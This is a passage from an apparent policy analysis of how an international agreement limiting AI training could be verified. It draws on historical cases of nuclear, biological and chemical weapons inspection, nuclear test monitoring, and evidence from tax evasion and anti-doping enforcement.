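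Investigations can also drag on without anyone refusing access. For 2021, the IAEA reported that it was still evaluating whether undeclared nuclear activities existed in 60 of the 132 states with the protocol in force.

The inspection system survived its failure to detect Iraq's nuclear weapons program because Iraq had not yet built a bomb, and governments had time to fix the rules. They might not get that time if the first serious failure of an AI agreement produced a superintelligence.

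### Natanz and Fordow

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Foreign intelligence services probably knew already. Construction had begun about two years earlier, but the rules Iran then followed did not require it to declare the plant until shortly before nuclear material arrived. In 2003, however, the IAEA found that Iran had broken the rules elsewhere by concealing enrichment work for 18 years. Part of the evidence was particles of enriched uranium that inspectors found in a Tehran workshop, even though Iran had renovated it before letting them take samples.

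Iran built another enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. It told the IAEA about the plant in September 2009, a few days before the American, British and French leaders announced that their intelligence services had found it. Iran said work had begun in 2007, so the plant had stayed secret for at least two years. Fordow had not enriched any uranium by the time it was disclosed.

These discoveries led to years of sanctions and then to a 2015 agreement that limited Iran's enrichment and gave inspectors wide access. The United States withdrew in 2018. Iran then expanded its enrichment and, in 2021, stopped applying the Additional Protocol. Exposure hurt Iran badly and gave other countries more than two decades to respond, but it did not settle whether Iran would eventually build a bomb.

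### After the strikes on Iran

Before June 2025, inspectors were visiting Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. On June 12 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit on June 13. Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined in. Nobody has inspected the plant since, and Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* that its exact location remains unconfirmed.

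The IAEA no longer knows where Iran keeps 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the roughly 90% used in weapons. If enriched further, that could be enough for up to ten bombs, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium are unaccounted for. Nuclear sites came under attack again in the war that began on February 28, 2026.

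In September 2026 the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant that month, but Iran kept them out of the bombed sites. On November 15 its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said the inspectors would stay shut out until the war was permanently over and the other side had met Iran's conditions. He suspected that the agency had requested access to find out how well American weapons had worked.

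Baker and colleagues suggest that, for AI agreements, inspectors could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as they say happens in nuclear nonproliferation. This makes sense if an innocent state has little to lose by admitting inspectors, but a state that has just been bombed may fear that they will help its enemies choose the next targets. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly points out that the IAEA's inability to check Iran's uranium is not evidence that the country has diverted it.

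The agency can still learn some things from satellite images. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that he had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities since June 2025. But satellite images cannot show how many containers of uranium are in a tunnel. The United States has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which suggests that U.S. intelligence also has gaps.

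The data center strikes that the MIRI draft permits might destroy most of a country's AI chips but also end the inspections that had kept track of the rest. The coalition would then have to search for the surviving chips without the country's help.

### Syria's reactor

On September 6, 2007, Israel bombed a building near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria. American officials later said it was a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help and suited to making plutonium for weapons. Work had started around 2001, so Syria kept it from the IAEA for about six years. Israeli intelligence had found the building and obtained photographs from inside.

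Syria cleared away the remains of the building and let inspectors visit once, in 2008. They found particles of processed uranium, but Syria refused further visits. The agency concluded in 2011 that it had "very likely" been a reactor, and its board referred Syria to the Security Council, which did nothing. By then, as Baker notes, the country was descending into civil war.

Israel's spies and air force therefore did in months what the international procedure had not finished in four years. Israel was lucky that the whole program seemed to depend on one building.

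### North Korea

American intelligence noticed North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon in 1982, two years after construction began. Miller recounts that analysts realized in 1984 that the reactor was larger than they had thought and better suited to producing plutonium. They became convinced that North Korea wanted nuclear weapons only in 1989. North Korea had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but it did not formally tell the IAEA about its reactors until 1992.

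When inspectors finally arrived in North Korea, they caught the government in a lie almost immediately. It said it had separated a small amount of plutonium in a single batch, but the inspectors' samples showed that it had done so several times and must have more than it declared. The agency concluded that North Korea had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

The United States turned to diplomacy because an attack could have started a war, and Seoul was in range of North Korean artillery. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium program in return for fuel and two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

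This was 24 years after the United States first spotted the reactor. Better detection would have helped early on, but by 1992 other countries knew enough to act. They lacked a response that was both safe and effective. The chance of detection, *p*, was high, and the chance of an effective response, *r*, was low. The freeze still delayed the bomb by several years.

### The cases side by side

| Program | What the state hid | How long | What exposed it | Weapon first? | Response |
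|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Uranium enrichment and weapon design | About 10 years | Defeat in war, a defector, then inspectors | No, though perhaps only a few years away | Inspectors dismantled the program |
| Iran, Natanz | Enrichment plant | About 2 years (earlier enrichment work: 18 years) | Exile group | No | Sanctions, 2015 agreement, strikes in 2025 and 2026 |
| Iran, Fordow | Enrichment plant inside a mountain | At least 2 years | American, British and French intelligence | No | More sanctions, then as for Natanz |
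| Syria | Reactor | About 6 years | Israeli intelligence | No | Israeli air strike, no action by the Security Council |
| North Korea | Reactor, plutonium separation | 2 years from the United States, 12 from the IAEA | American intelligence, then inspectors' samples | Yes, in 2006 | Talks, a freeze, sanctions |

The cases support the argument that a violator has trouble keeping a long project hidden. Spies, exiles, defectors and inspectors each exposed something, and a government could not easily guard against all of them. Exposure often took years, but it usually came before the government had a bomb because building one took even longer.

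North Korea also supports the skeptics' point that a successful violation is hard to reverse. Still, its success did not make the treaty worthless to other states. Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the treaty. None acquired them as a member, and six have never acquired them.

### How accurate intelligence has been

No good figure exists for the share of secret nuclear programs that other countries detected in time. Miller comes closest, using 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were seeking nuclear weapons. Two other researchers had scored each assessment of a program's progress as correct, too high or too low.

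The United States underestimated nuclear progress in 51.5% of its assessments of countries without a nuclear energy program, and in 14.8% of those of countries that had or were building power reactors. The difference remained after Miller controlled for the date of the assessment and whether the country was an American ally or adversary.

| | Too low | Correct | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| No energy program (33 assessments) | 17 | 11 | 5 |
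| Energy program (27 assessments) | 4 | 10 | 13 |
| All (60 assessments) | 21 | 21 | 18 |

These counts follow from Miller's percentages. Only about a third of the assessments were correct, whether or not the country had a nuclear energy program. When it did, overestimates were more common and underestimates less so. Miller argues that energy programs attract attention because they involve foreign suppliers, visible reactors and inspectors. A large legal AI industry might likewise make a covert project easier to notice while producing more false alarms.

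Analysts may know about a reactor and misjudge how soon it will produce a bomb, so an underestimate does not always mean they missed the program. Governments also choose which assessments to declassify, and Miller warns that they may have released too few of their underestimates, in which case the real record would be worse than the declassified one.

*Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, which compared American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina, says earlier research on American intelligence had mostly found overestimates. The paper's own evidence suggests that agencies did not habitually exaggerate unless they expected an arms race. That exception matters for AI because the United States and China already think they are in an arms race.

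According to the same study, British intelligence told ministers in 1969 that it could give six months' notice of an Indian nuclear test in the atmosphere, and longer for a full-scale underground test, but that India could carry out a simple demonstration at short notice. India exploded a device underground in 1974, and British intelligence gave no warning beforehand.

Gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium at Natanz and Fordow, are especially hard to detect because they need no reactor and give off almost no signs that an outsider could notice. Miller cites Scott Kemp's finding that most countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so undetected.

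### Programs missing from the record

Nobody can count the secret programs that nobody has ever discovered. Suppose inspectors expose a fraction *d* of all programs, and a fraction *e* of those they miss become public later. The detection rate in the historical record is then

*d*/(*d* + (1 − *d*)*e*).

If there are 20 programs and inspectors expose ten, the true detection rate is 50%. But if only two of the other ten ever come to light, historians will know of 12 programs and think inspectors caught 83% of them.

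South Africa shows that a successful program can stay out of the record for years. It built six nuclear weapons, mostly in the 1980s, and took them apart before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It disclosed the program only in 1993. Foreign governments had strong suspicions, but according to Miller, American intelligence mostly underestimated the program.

Baker gives two reasons to doubt that many such secrets remain. A state usually wants others to know about its nuclear weapons, because they deter attack and bring prestige. New leaders, or existing leaders whose interests have changed, may also reveal past programs, as happened to varying degrees in Yugoslavia, Brazil and Libya. The first reason barely applies to programs that a government quietly abandoned. It would also be weaker for AI, since a project seeking a decisive lead would want to hide its progress until it had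 one.

The record also leaves out governments that never started a program because they expected to get caught, so it makes inspections look less useful than they are. Some states gave up before their programs became famous. Taiwan and South Korea ended theirs in the late 1970s after the United States threatened, among other things, to cut off supplies for their nuclear power plants. Foreign chip suppliers could put similar pressure on a country that depends on them.

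### Uranium and AI chips

Baker's 2023 study was an early attempt to draw lessons from this history for AI treaties. He considers rules on training runs that use thousands of specialized chips, and concludes that the foreseeable verification problems could become no worse than those governments have already handled for nuclear weapons. Nearly all states disclose where their nuclear power plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they based nuclear missiles. He roughly calculates that inspecting AI chips would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less.

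His optimism depends on two preparations. Researchers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to check what a chip has done without exposing its owner's secrets. Governments would also need to set up at least a limited inspection system early, so they could expand it quickly if they became more worried. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones.

An AI agreement between the United States and China might have more in common with the Soviet-American missile treaties than with the IAEA's work. Under the three treaties with extensive inspections, each side visited only the other's declared sites, between 10 and 28 times a year, and used satellites and spies to look for secret ones. Baker found only one accusation of serious secret cheating under these treaties, over a Russian missile. But a new missile needs test flights that other countries can observe, while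 an AI developer can test a model inside the data center.

Nuclear material is also better evidence than AI chips. Weapons-grade uranium has few civilian uses, so inspectors who find a particle of it in the wrong place have good reason to ask for an explanation. AI chips are common and legal, and the ones in a secret training project may look identical to those running a bank's customer service. The MIRI draft partly avoids this problem by making any unregistered cluster above its size limit a violation, whatever the owner uses it for. But if the owner had already moved the chips, inspectors could not learn what had been there by swabbing the walls.

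In some respects, AI should be easier to police than nuclear programs. Many countries can mine uranium or build centrifuges, but very few companies can make advanced chips, and a large data center uses far more electricity than a small centrifuge plant. This advantage shrinks as forbidden AI work requires fewer chips. AI may also change the race between technologies for hiding nuclear programs and technologies for finding them, which *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) simulates. In the paper's most extreme scenario, AI removes key obstacles to building a bomb, but that result depends on the simulation's assumptions about how fast each side improves.

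The biggest difference may be speed. Fordow stayed secret for at least two years without producing anything. At the speeds assumed earlier, a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete six training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP in that time. Repairing a weak agreement could also take too long. Governments took six years after the discoveries in Iraq to approve the Additional Protocol, and many more to persuade most states to adopt it. If the computing needed for a given AI capability fell by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of about 700 in six.

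## Biological weapons, chemical weapons and nuclear tests

Governments have tried to prohibit both biological weapons and nuclear tests, and their ability to enforce the rules has depended a good deal on how visible violations were. A biological weapons laboratory may look just like a vaccine laboratory. By contrast, an enrichment plant sheds particles that inspectors can identify years later, and seismometers on other continents can detect a nuclear explosion.

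### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and then broke it on a large scale. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, whose official purpose was to make drugs and vaccines. It did make some, but it also developed weapons from diseases such as anthrax and smallpox. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, estimated that the whole weapons program, including the army's laboratories, employed about 60,000 people at its peak.

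In April 1979, a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. The United States asked for an explanation the next year, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Several American scientists found this plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson and his colleagues then interviewed the victims' families and mapped the cases. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, which contaminated meat could not explain. Other governments had suspected a violation within a year, but it took 13 years to settle the matter.

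The decisive evidence about the program's size came from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 during a trip to Paris. Britain and the United States raised his account privately with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, instead of accusing him in public while they were negotiating with him over Germany and nuclear arms. Soviet officials denied everything but let a British and American team visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. The visitors left unconvinced. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said. Yeltsin ordered an end to the program that year, but foreign inspectors never got into the main military laboratories, so outsiders can't be sure how much of the program stopped.

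### How often insiders talk

This history is hard to reconcile with the claim that large secret projects always leak. Western intelligence agencies had suspicions from the 1970s, but the program ran for 14 years while the convention was in force before an insider told them how big it was.

If 60,000 people worked on the program throughout those 14 years, there was roughly one revelation of this kind per 840,000 person-years of work. At that rate, a covert AI project with 1,000 staff would have less than a 1% chance of producing a defector like Pasechnik in three years.

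That is probably too pessimistic. Most Soviet employees knew only their own part of the work, and very few could travel abroad. If only 1,000 of them knew enough to expose the program, the rate becomes one revelation per 14,000 person-years. An AI project with 1,000 staff who knew as much would then have about a 19% chance of exposure in three years. A rate based on one defector is little better than a guess, but even 19% is far from certainty. The chance would be lower if the project told only a few dozen people what they were building.

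The Soviet Union controlled its borders and its press more tightly than most governments can today, and its scientists could tell themselves that the Americans were doing the same. AI researchers who believed their project could kill everyone might be more willing to talk, as the whistleblower schemes for AI assume, but they would still need a way to reach someone abroad.

As with nuclear programs, nobody can count the biological weapons programs that were never discovered. A biological program also needs no large reactor or enrichment plant, so there may be less for outsiders to find.

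### Syria's incomplete declaration

The Chemical Weapons Convention does have inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Their hardest case was Syria.

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the next month, under the threat of American air strikes. Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* reports that Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation removed and destroyed. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

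But the inspectors found so many gaps and contradictions that they never accepted the declaration as accurate and complete. They have raised 26 issues with it since 2014. By May 2026 they had resolved only seven, and the other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified chemical agents and munitions.

Syria kept using chemical weapons. The OPCW blamed its air force for sarin and chlorine attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Investigation Confirms Syria Responsible for Three Chemical Attacks in 2017*. OPCW (2023) found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian military helicopter dropped two chlorine cylinders on apartment buildings in Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people whom investigators could name.

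Sarin has almost no use except as a weapon, but chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical that cities use to treat water, so a country can't give up its whole supply. In Douma, Syria, the violation of the chemical weapons ban became unmistakable only when chlorine cylinders fell on the city in 2018.

Inspectors were good at showing that Syria's account was inconsistent, but much worse at finding what was missing. Other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention could have demanded a challenge inspection, but no member demanded one anywhere in the convention's first 25 years. The MIRI draft agreement by Scher and colleagues relies on such inspections for AI. Governments would have more reason to demand them under that agreement, because a hidden AI project could threaten every member, but the chemical weapons precedent is discouraging.

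The other members did not respond very effectively either. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in 2017 and attacked again with Britain and France in 2018, while Russia used its veto to shut down a team of UN and OPCW investigators. In July 2020 the OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the open issues. Syria did neither, and the members suspended some of its rights in 2021.

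Disarmament still took 1,300 tonnes of chemicals away from a government that was willing to use them. That probably saved many lives, since the damage chemical weapons do depends on how many a government has. A similar success against a secret AI project would be almost worthless if the project could build a superintelligence with 1% of its original chips.

### What turned up after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. Meanwhile, Israel bombed known chemical weapons stocks to keep them from extremists, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*.

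Assad's government had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons. The OPCW now had information about more than 100 others, though some of these leads may be false alarms. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 locations and thought that at least four might be sites Syria should have declared. The United Nations' *Syria Chemical Weapons Concerns Widen with New Evidence* reported in September 2025 that samples from one site contained traces of nerve agents.

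The largest find came in May 2026. *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found* (Karabacak and Demir, 2026) reports that Syrian teams counted 54 aerial bombs of the kind used at Ltamenah, 25 munitions like those fired at Ghouta, and materials for making sarin. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that the government had corrected the old declaration in June, adding a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, and two sites where it was storing the newly found material (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026).

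Inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August. The bombs belonged to the convention's third category, which *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (Reuters, 2026) describes as unfilled munitions and related equipment. They prove that Assad's government lied, but not that it kept a large stock of poison to fill them. The search continues, and *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that in early November inspectors identified more equipment that they suspect belonged to the program.

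Finding these munitions took 17 months, even though the government wanted to find them, had arrested 18 suspects and was handing over thousands of documents. Land mines, war and missing records slowed the work, and evidence kept disappearing. When inspectors went to examine 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo in January 2026, after Syria had reported them, the cylinders were gone.

If an AI agreement began with a false declaration, inspectors could face a similar problem for years. They would have better purchase records than the OPCW did, but chips are easier to move than a chemical plant.

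### Three inspections or seven

A nuclear test is far easier to detect than a hidden bomb casing, but in 1963 seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted to inspect suspicious sites, while the Soviet Union worried about spies. According to an August 2026 article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, the two countries tried to ban all nuclear tests but disagreed about the number of on-site inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the Americans wanted seven.

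Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government would accept, not findings from seismology. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, so compromising on five might not have produced a complete ban. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which other countries could detect from a distance. It did not ban underground tests, and the two countries later conducted more than a thousand of them.

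Better seismology could have settled the dispute by reducing the number of inspections needed, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that instruments record 100 suspicious tremors in a year, that five are nuclear tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections give them a 14% chance of visiting at least one test site, and seven give them a 31% chance. If better instruments identify 80 of the tremors as earthquakes, leaving 20 suspicious ones, three inspections give a 60% chance.

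### How test monitoring improved

Seismologists got better at distinguishing nuclear tests from earthquakes at a distance. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, while in an earthquake two masses of rock slide past each other. Earthquakes therefore produce stronger surface waves than explosions do, relative to the waves that pass through the Earth's interior. More sensitive instruments and faster computers let scientists use such differences to identify ever smaller events.

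A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. American analysts had overestimated the size of some Soviet explosions because seismic waves lose less energy in the rock beneath the main Soviet test site than beneath the one in Nevada. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, which helped to resolve the dispute.

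The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits every nuclear explosion. It has not taken effect because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not. Its global monitoring network operates anyway, with about nine-tenths of the planned 337 stations and laboratories now working. The stations use seismometers, underwater microphones, detectors of very low-pitched sound in the air, and filters that catch radioactive particles and gases. The designers aimed to detect a one-kiloton explosion anywhere, and in much of the world the network can detect smaller ones.

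North Korea's six nuclear tests have shown what the network can detect. The first, in October 2006, had a yield of less than one kiloton. The network was a little over half built, but 22 stations recorded the blast, and two weeks later one in northern Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon. More than 100 stations recorded the sixth test, in September 2017, which was more than a hundred times as powerful as the first. Radioactive gas is less dependable evidence, because a well-sealed tunnel may hold most of it in. The network detected gas that could be clearly linked to a test after only two of the six.

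North Korea announced all six of its tests and gave several days' notice of the first, so the record shows how well the network detects small explosions that a government wants known. A government that tried to muffle a very small explosion would have a better chance of escaping detection. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to the ban on all explosions, which Russia denied. Seismologists have not been able to settle disputes about tests that small.

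A state could have hidden much larger nuclear tests in 1963 than it could today, so detection has improved a lot. That improvement took decades, and seismologists had two advantages that AI inspectors lack. A one-kiloton explosion shakes the ground as hard now as it did then, whereas the computing needed for a given AI capability falls every year. Seismologists could also practice on thousands of earthquakes and hundreds of known tests, but there is no known covert training run for AI inspectors to practice on.

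### Transparency and security

The dispute over three or seven inspections illustrates a general problem. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the state under inspection. For example, an inspector who counts missiles also learns where they are, which would help an enemy target them. If no level of monitoring satisfies both sides, they cannot reach an agreement, even if both would be better off with fewer weapons.

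Let *a* be the least access that would satisfy the inspecting side, and *b* the most that the other side can safely allow. An agreement is possible only if

*a* ≤ *b*.

In 1963, the United States wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the Soviet Union would accept at most three. Better seismology reduces the number of inspections needed for verification. It has little effect on the number the inspected country will accept, because a seismometer in another country reveals hardly anything except that the ground shook.

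The fear that inspectors would spy was reasonable. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the security services that protected Saddam Hussein. Such reports make other governments more reluctant to admit inspectors.

*Dual Use Deception*, by Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe, describes two features of a technology that affect how bad the problem is. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell the technology's military uses from its civilian ones. If they look alike, monitors have to inspect more closely. The second is integration, or how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the civilian economy. If integration is high, close inspection will reveal many secrets unrelated to the agreement.

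War on the Rocks contrasts missile silos with fermenters. A silo is a large, fixed structure that satellites can see, while a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or germ weapons inside a factory full of trade secrets. The Soviet Union exploited this overlap by hiding weapons work inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization. Later negotiations to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention failed, partly because of disputes over commercial secrets and defensive research. The table extends this comparison to the other cases.

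| Activity | Can outsiders tell it from legal activity? | Integration with other work | Main way of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Yes, from satellites | Low | Satellites, some visits |
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Yes, from other continents | Low | Remote sensors |
| Underground nuclear tests | Often not in 1963, mostly yes now | Low | Remote sensors |
| Chemical weapons | Sarin yes, chlorine not until someone uses it | High | Declarations and inspections |
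| Biological weapons | Rarely | High | No regular inspections |
| Large AI data centers | The building yes, its work no | Very high | Still to be settled |
| Small AI clusters | Rarely | Very high | Still to be settled |

### Where AI data centers fit

Like a missile silo, a site with 100,000 chips is big, stays in one place and needs a lot of power. But a satellite can't show whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. A site with 100 chips is more like a fermenter used to make biological weapons, because even the building looks ordinary. If training keeps getting cheaper, more of the dangerous work will move from large sites to small ones.

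Rules can make violations easier to distinguish from permitted activity. The MIRI draft forbids large unregistered clusters whatever their use, so inspectors need to examine what chips are doing only at declared sites. A complete shutdown would be even easier to check, since a power meter can show that a data center is off without revealing anything about its owner's models. The strictest rule may therefore require the least intrusive monitoring, though few governments would accept a shutdown to avoid inspections.

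Governments could also reduce integration by moving military and intelligence work to separate data centers. Inspectors could then look closely at commercial sites without learning military secrets. But the military sites would be the obvious place to cheat, so each side would want some assurance about the other's. Inspecting commercial sites could also expose company secrets, and a rival state could benefit from learning how a leading developer trains its models.

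### When better monitoring exposes more secrets

The War on the Rocks article considers an agreement more modest than a ban, in which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above some amount of computing and let the other side monitor it. Both could keep developing AI but could not surprise each other. The article concedes that this makes sense only if a small lead is unlikely to last. If a lead could become permanent, the country in front would have no reason to warn its rival.

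To confirm that a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and for what. The same information would show how quickly a country could mobilize its computing, where the bottlenecks are and which sites serve the armed forces. Even a series of summary reports could reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments.

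New monitoring technology may let inspectors learn more while intruding less, but the article calls this "only half of the ledger" because the same technology can expose other secrets. An AI system that finds a forbidden training run by combining chip records, electricity use, satellite images and job advertisements can use the same data to estimate when a rival will finish its next model. Inspectors would also want to keep old records and re-examine them. These records become more revealing as analysis improves, so the state that supplied them has to consider what else a later tool might find.

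Better analysis can lower both *a* and *b* in the inequality. Suppose AI tools reduced the number of visits inspectors needed from seven to six, but made each visit so revealing that the other side would accept only one instead of three. The gap between the two sides would grow from four visits to five, even though the inspectors had become better at their job.

The article's main claim is that solving one verification problem can worsen another. To protect their secrets, states restrict what monitors may see. The restrictions leave some uncertainty, which domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand more access, and this threatens the secrets again.

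The article proposes a remedy it calls filterability. A monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. For example, a chip might prove that it had performed fewer operations than permitted without disclosing what they were. Whether this would work against a determined government "remains conjecture", according to the article.

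The history of nuclear test monitoring suggests that better technology does not have to deepen the conflict. Better sensors made a test ban easier to check because they could stay outside the country being monitored and measured little except explosions. The closest equivalent for AI is searching for undeclared data centers using satellites and foreign sales records, which requires no access to the chips. The article's warning applies most to monitoring declared sites, where the sensors are close to the secrets.

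The article assumes two rivals that want some warning but otherwise intend to keep competing. Leaders who shared MIRI's fears might accept more exposure, and a halt to frontier training would leave fewer new secrets to protect.

Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty after a change of leadership or social unrest can make arms control possible. Rivals that used to rely on informal understandings may then agree to light monitoring, while those that expected deception may risk intensive inspections. In Syria, a change of leadership opened archives and weapons sites that 11 years of OPCW demands had failed to open. But the parties to a treaty cannot control when such a change happens, and the violator may finish its work first.

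## Evidence from tax evasion, doping and other fraud

Tax authorities and banks know much more than weapons inspectors about how often people break rules and how violators respond to new checks, because they deal with cheats every day, while inspectors have caught only a handful of governments cheating. But tax authorities and banks also accept that some violations will succeed, which enforcers of a limit on AI might not be able to do.

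### Income that someone else reports

Danish employers and banks tell the tax authority how much they have paid each person. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, ran a field experiment to test how much this reporting affects evasion. They randomly chose half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers for a thorough audit and left the rest unaudited. The next year they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

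The auditors found that people had hidden about 0.3% of the income reported by third parties, but about 42% of self-reported income. Because third parties report most Danish income, overall evasion was only around 2%. Past audits and threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income, but had no effect on third-party-reported income, almost all of which was already declared.

Kleven and colleagues found that the type of income predicted evasion much better than personal characteristics did, which is evidence against the idea that people with self-reported income evade more simply because they are less honest. They concluded that most Danes comply because they are unable to cheat rather than because they are unwilling to.

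American figures show the same pattern. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) published these rates in *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024).

| Who else reports the income | Share misreported |
|---|---|
| A third party, which also withholds the tax (wages, for example) | 1% |
| A third party, without withholding | 6% |
| Almost nobody (small business owners, for example) | 55% |

The rates come from audits for tax years 2014 to 2016. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) says the agency adjusts the audit results for income its examiners missed, but that the projections do not fully cover foreign income, illegal activities or digital assets. The agency was due to publish an update in fall 2025, but the 2022 projection was still the latest in mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*.

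The IRS audits fewer than 1% of individual returns each year, but its computers compare the wages on each return with the employer's report, so a false figure shows up as a mismatch. This helps explain why employees report their wages so honestly. In the deterrence condition described earlier, the detection probability *p* is close to 1 for wages and much lower for a plumber's cash income.

Collecting unpaid tax afterwards works much less well. The IRS projects that Americans failed to pay $696 billion of their 2022 taxes on time and will eventually pay only $90 billion of this, or 13%. The government still ends up with about 87% of all the tax it is owed, which is enough to keep it running.

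### How tax evaders adapt

When a tax authority starts checking one number, evaders may falsify another. Ecuador's government told companies that their declared revenue was lower than third-party records showed. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal found in *Dodging the Taxman* (2017) that the companies corrected their revenue but raised their reported costs, which were harder to check, by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue, so the government collected very little additional tax.

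An AI agreement could have the same weakness. If inspectors used production records to calculate hidden capacity but accepted a government's word about how many chips had worn out, the government could exaggerate that number. Inspectors would need to see the worn-out chips and destroy them.

Third-party reporting also fails if the third party helps the evader. *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (2017) points out that random audits miss sophisticated evasion by the very rich, because the samples include too few very rich people and auditors lack the resources to trace money through banks and shell companies. The study instead matched customer lists leaked from HSBC's Swiss private bank and the Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca with Scandinavian tax and wealth records. The richest 0.01% of households evaded a quarter or more of their taxes, compared with about 3% for the average household.

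The evidence from tax evasion is discouraging for AI enforcement because the most dangerous violators would resemble the clients of a secretive bank more than employees, whose wages are reported by their employers. A government that owned its chip factories could tell them what to report. Random checks might find ordinary companies complying but miss the one project that mattered.

Even tax authorities, with decades of audits, know little about deliberate evasion. *Tax Fraud* (September 2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, estimated that fraud costs between $116 billion and $304 billion a year. That is roughly 2% to 6% of the tax owed, according to Reilly's *Tax fraud could cost US more than $300 billion annually, GAO finds*. The head of the IRS objected that the GAO had defined fraud so broadly that it included ordinary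 noncompliance. An estimate of covert AI development would rest on much weaker evidence than either side's position in that dispute.

### Athletes who pass their tests

Anti-doping laboratories test several hundred thousand blood and urine samples a year, and only 1% to 2% are positive. The Athlete Biological Passport, which tracks an athlete's blood values over time, suggests that about 14% of athletes dope. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Rolf Ulrich, Harrison Pope and colleagues, 2018) reports much higher figures from directly surveying 2,167 athletes at the 2011 world championships in South Korea and the 2011 Pan-Arab Games in Qatar.

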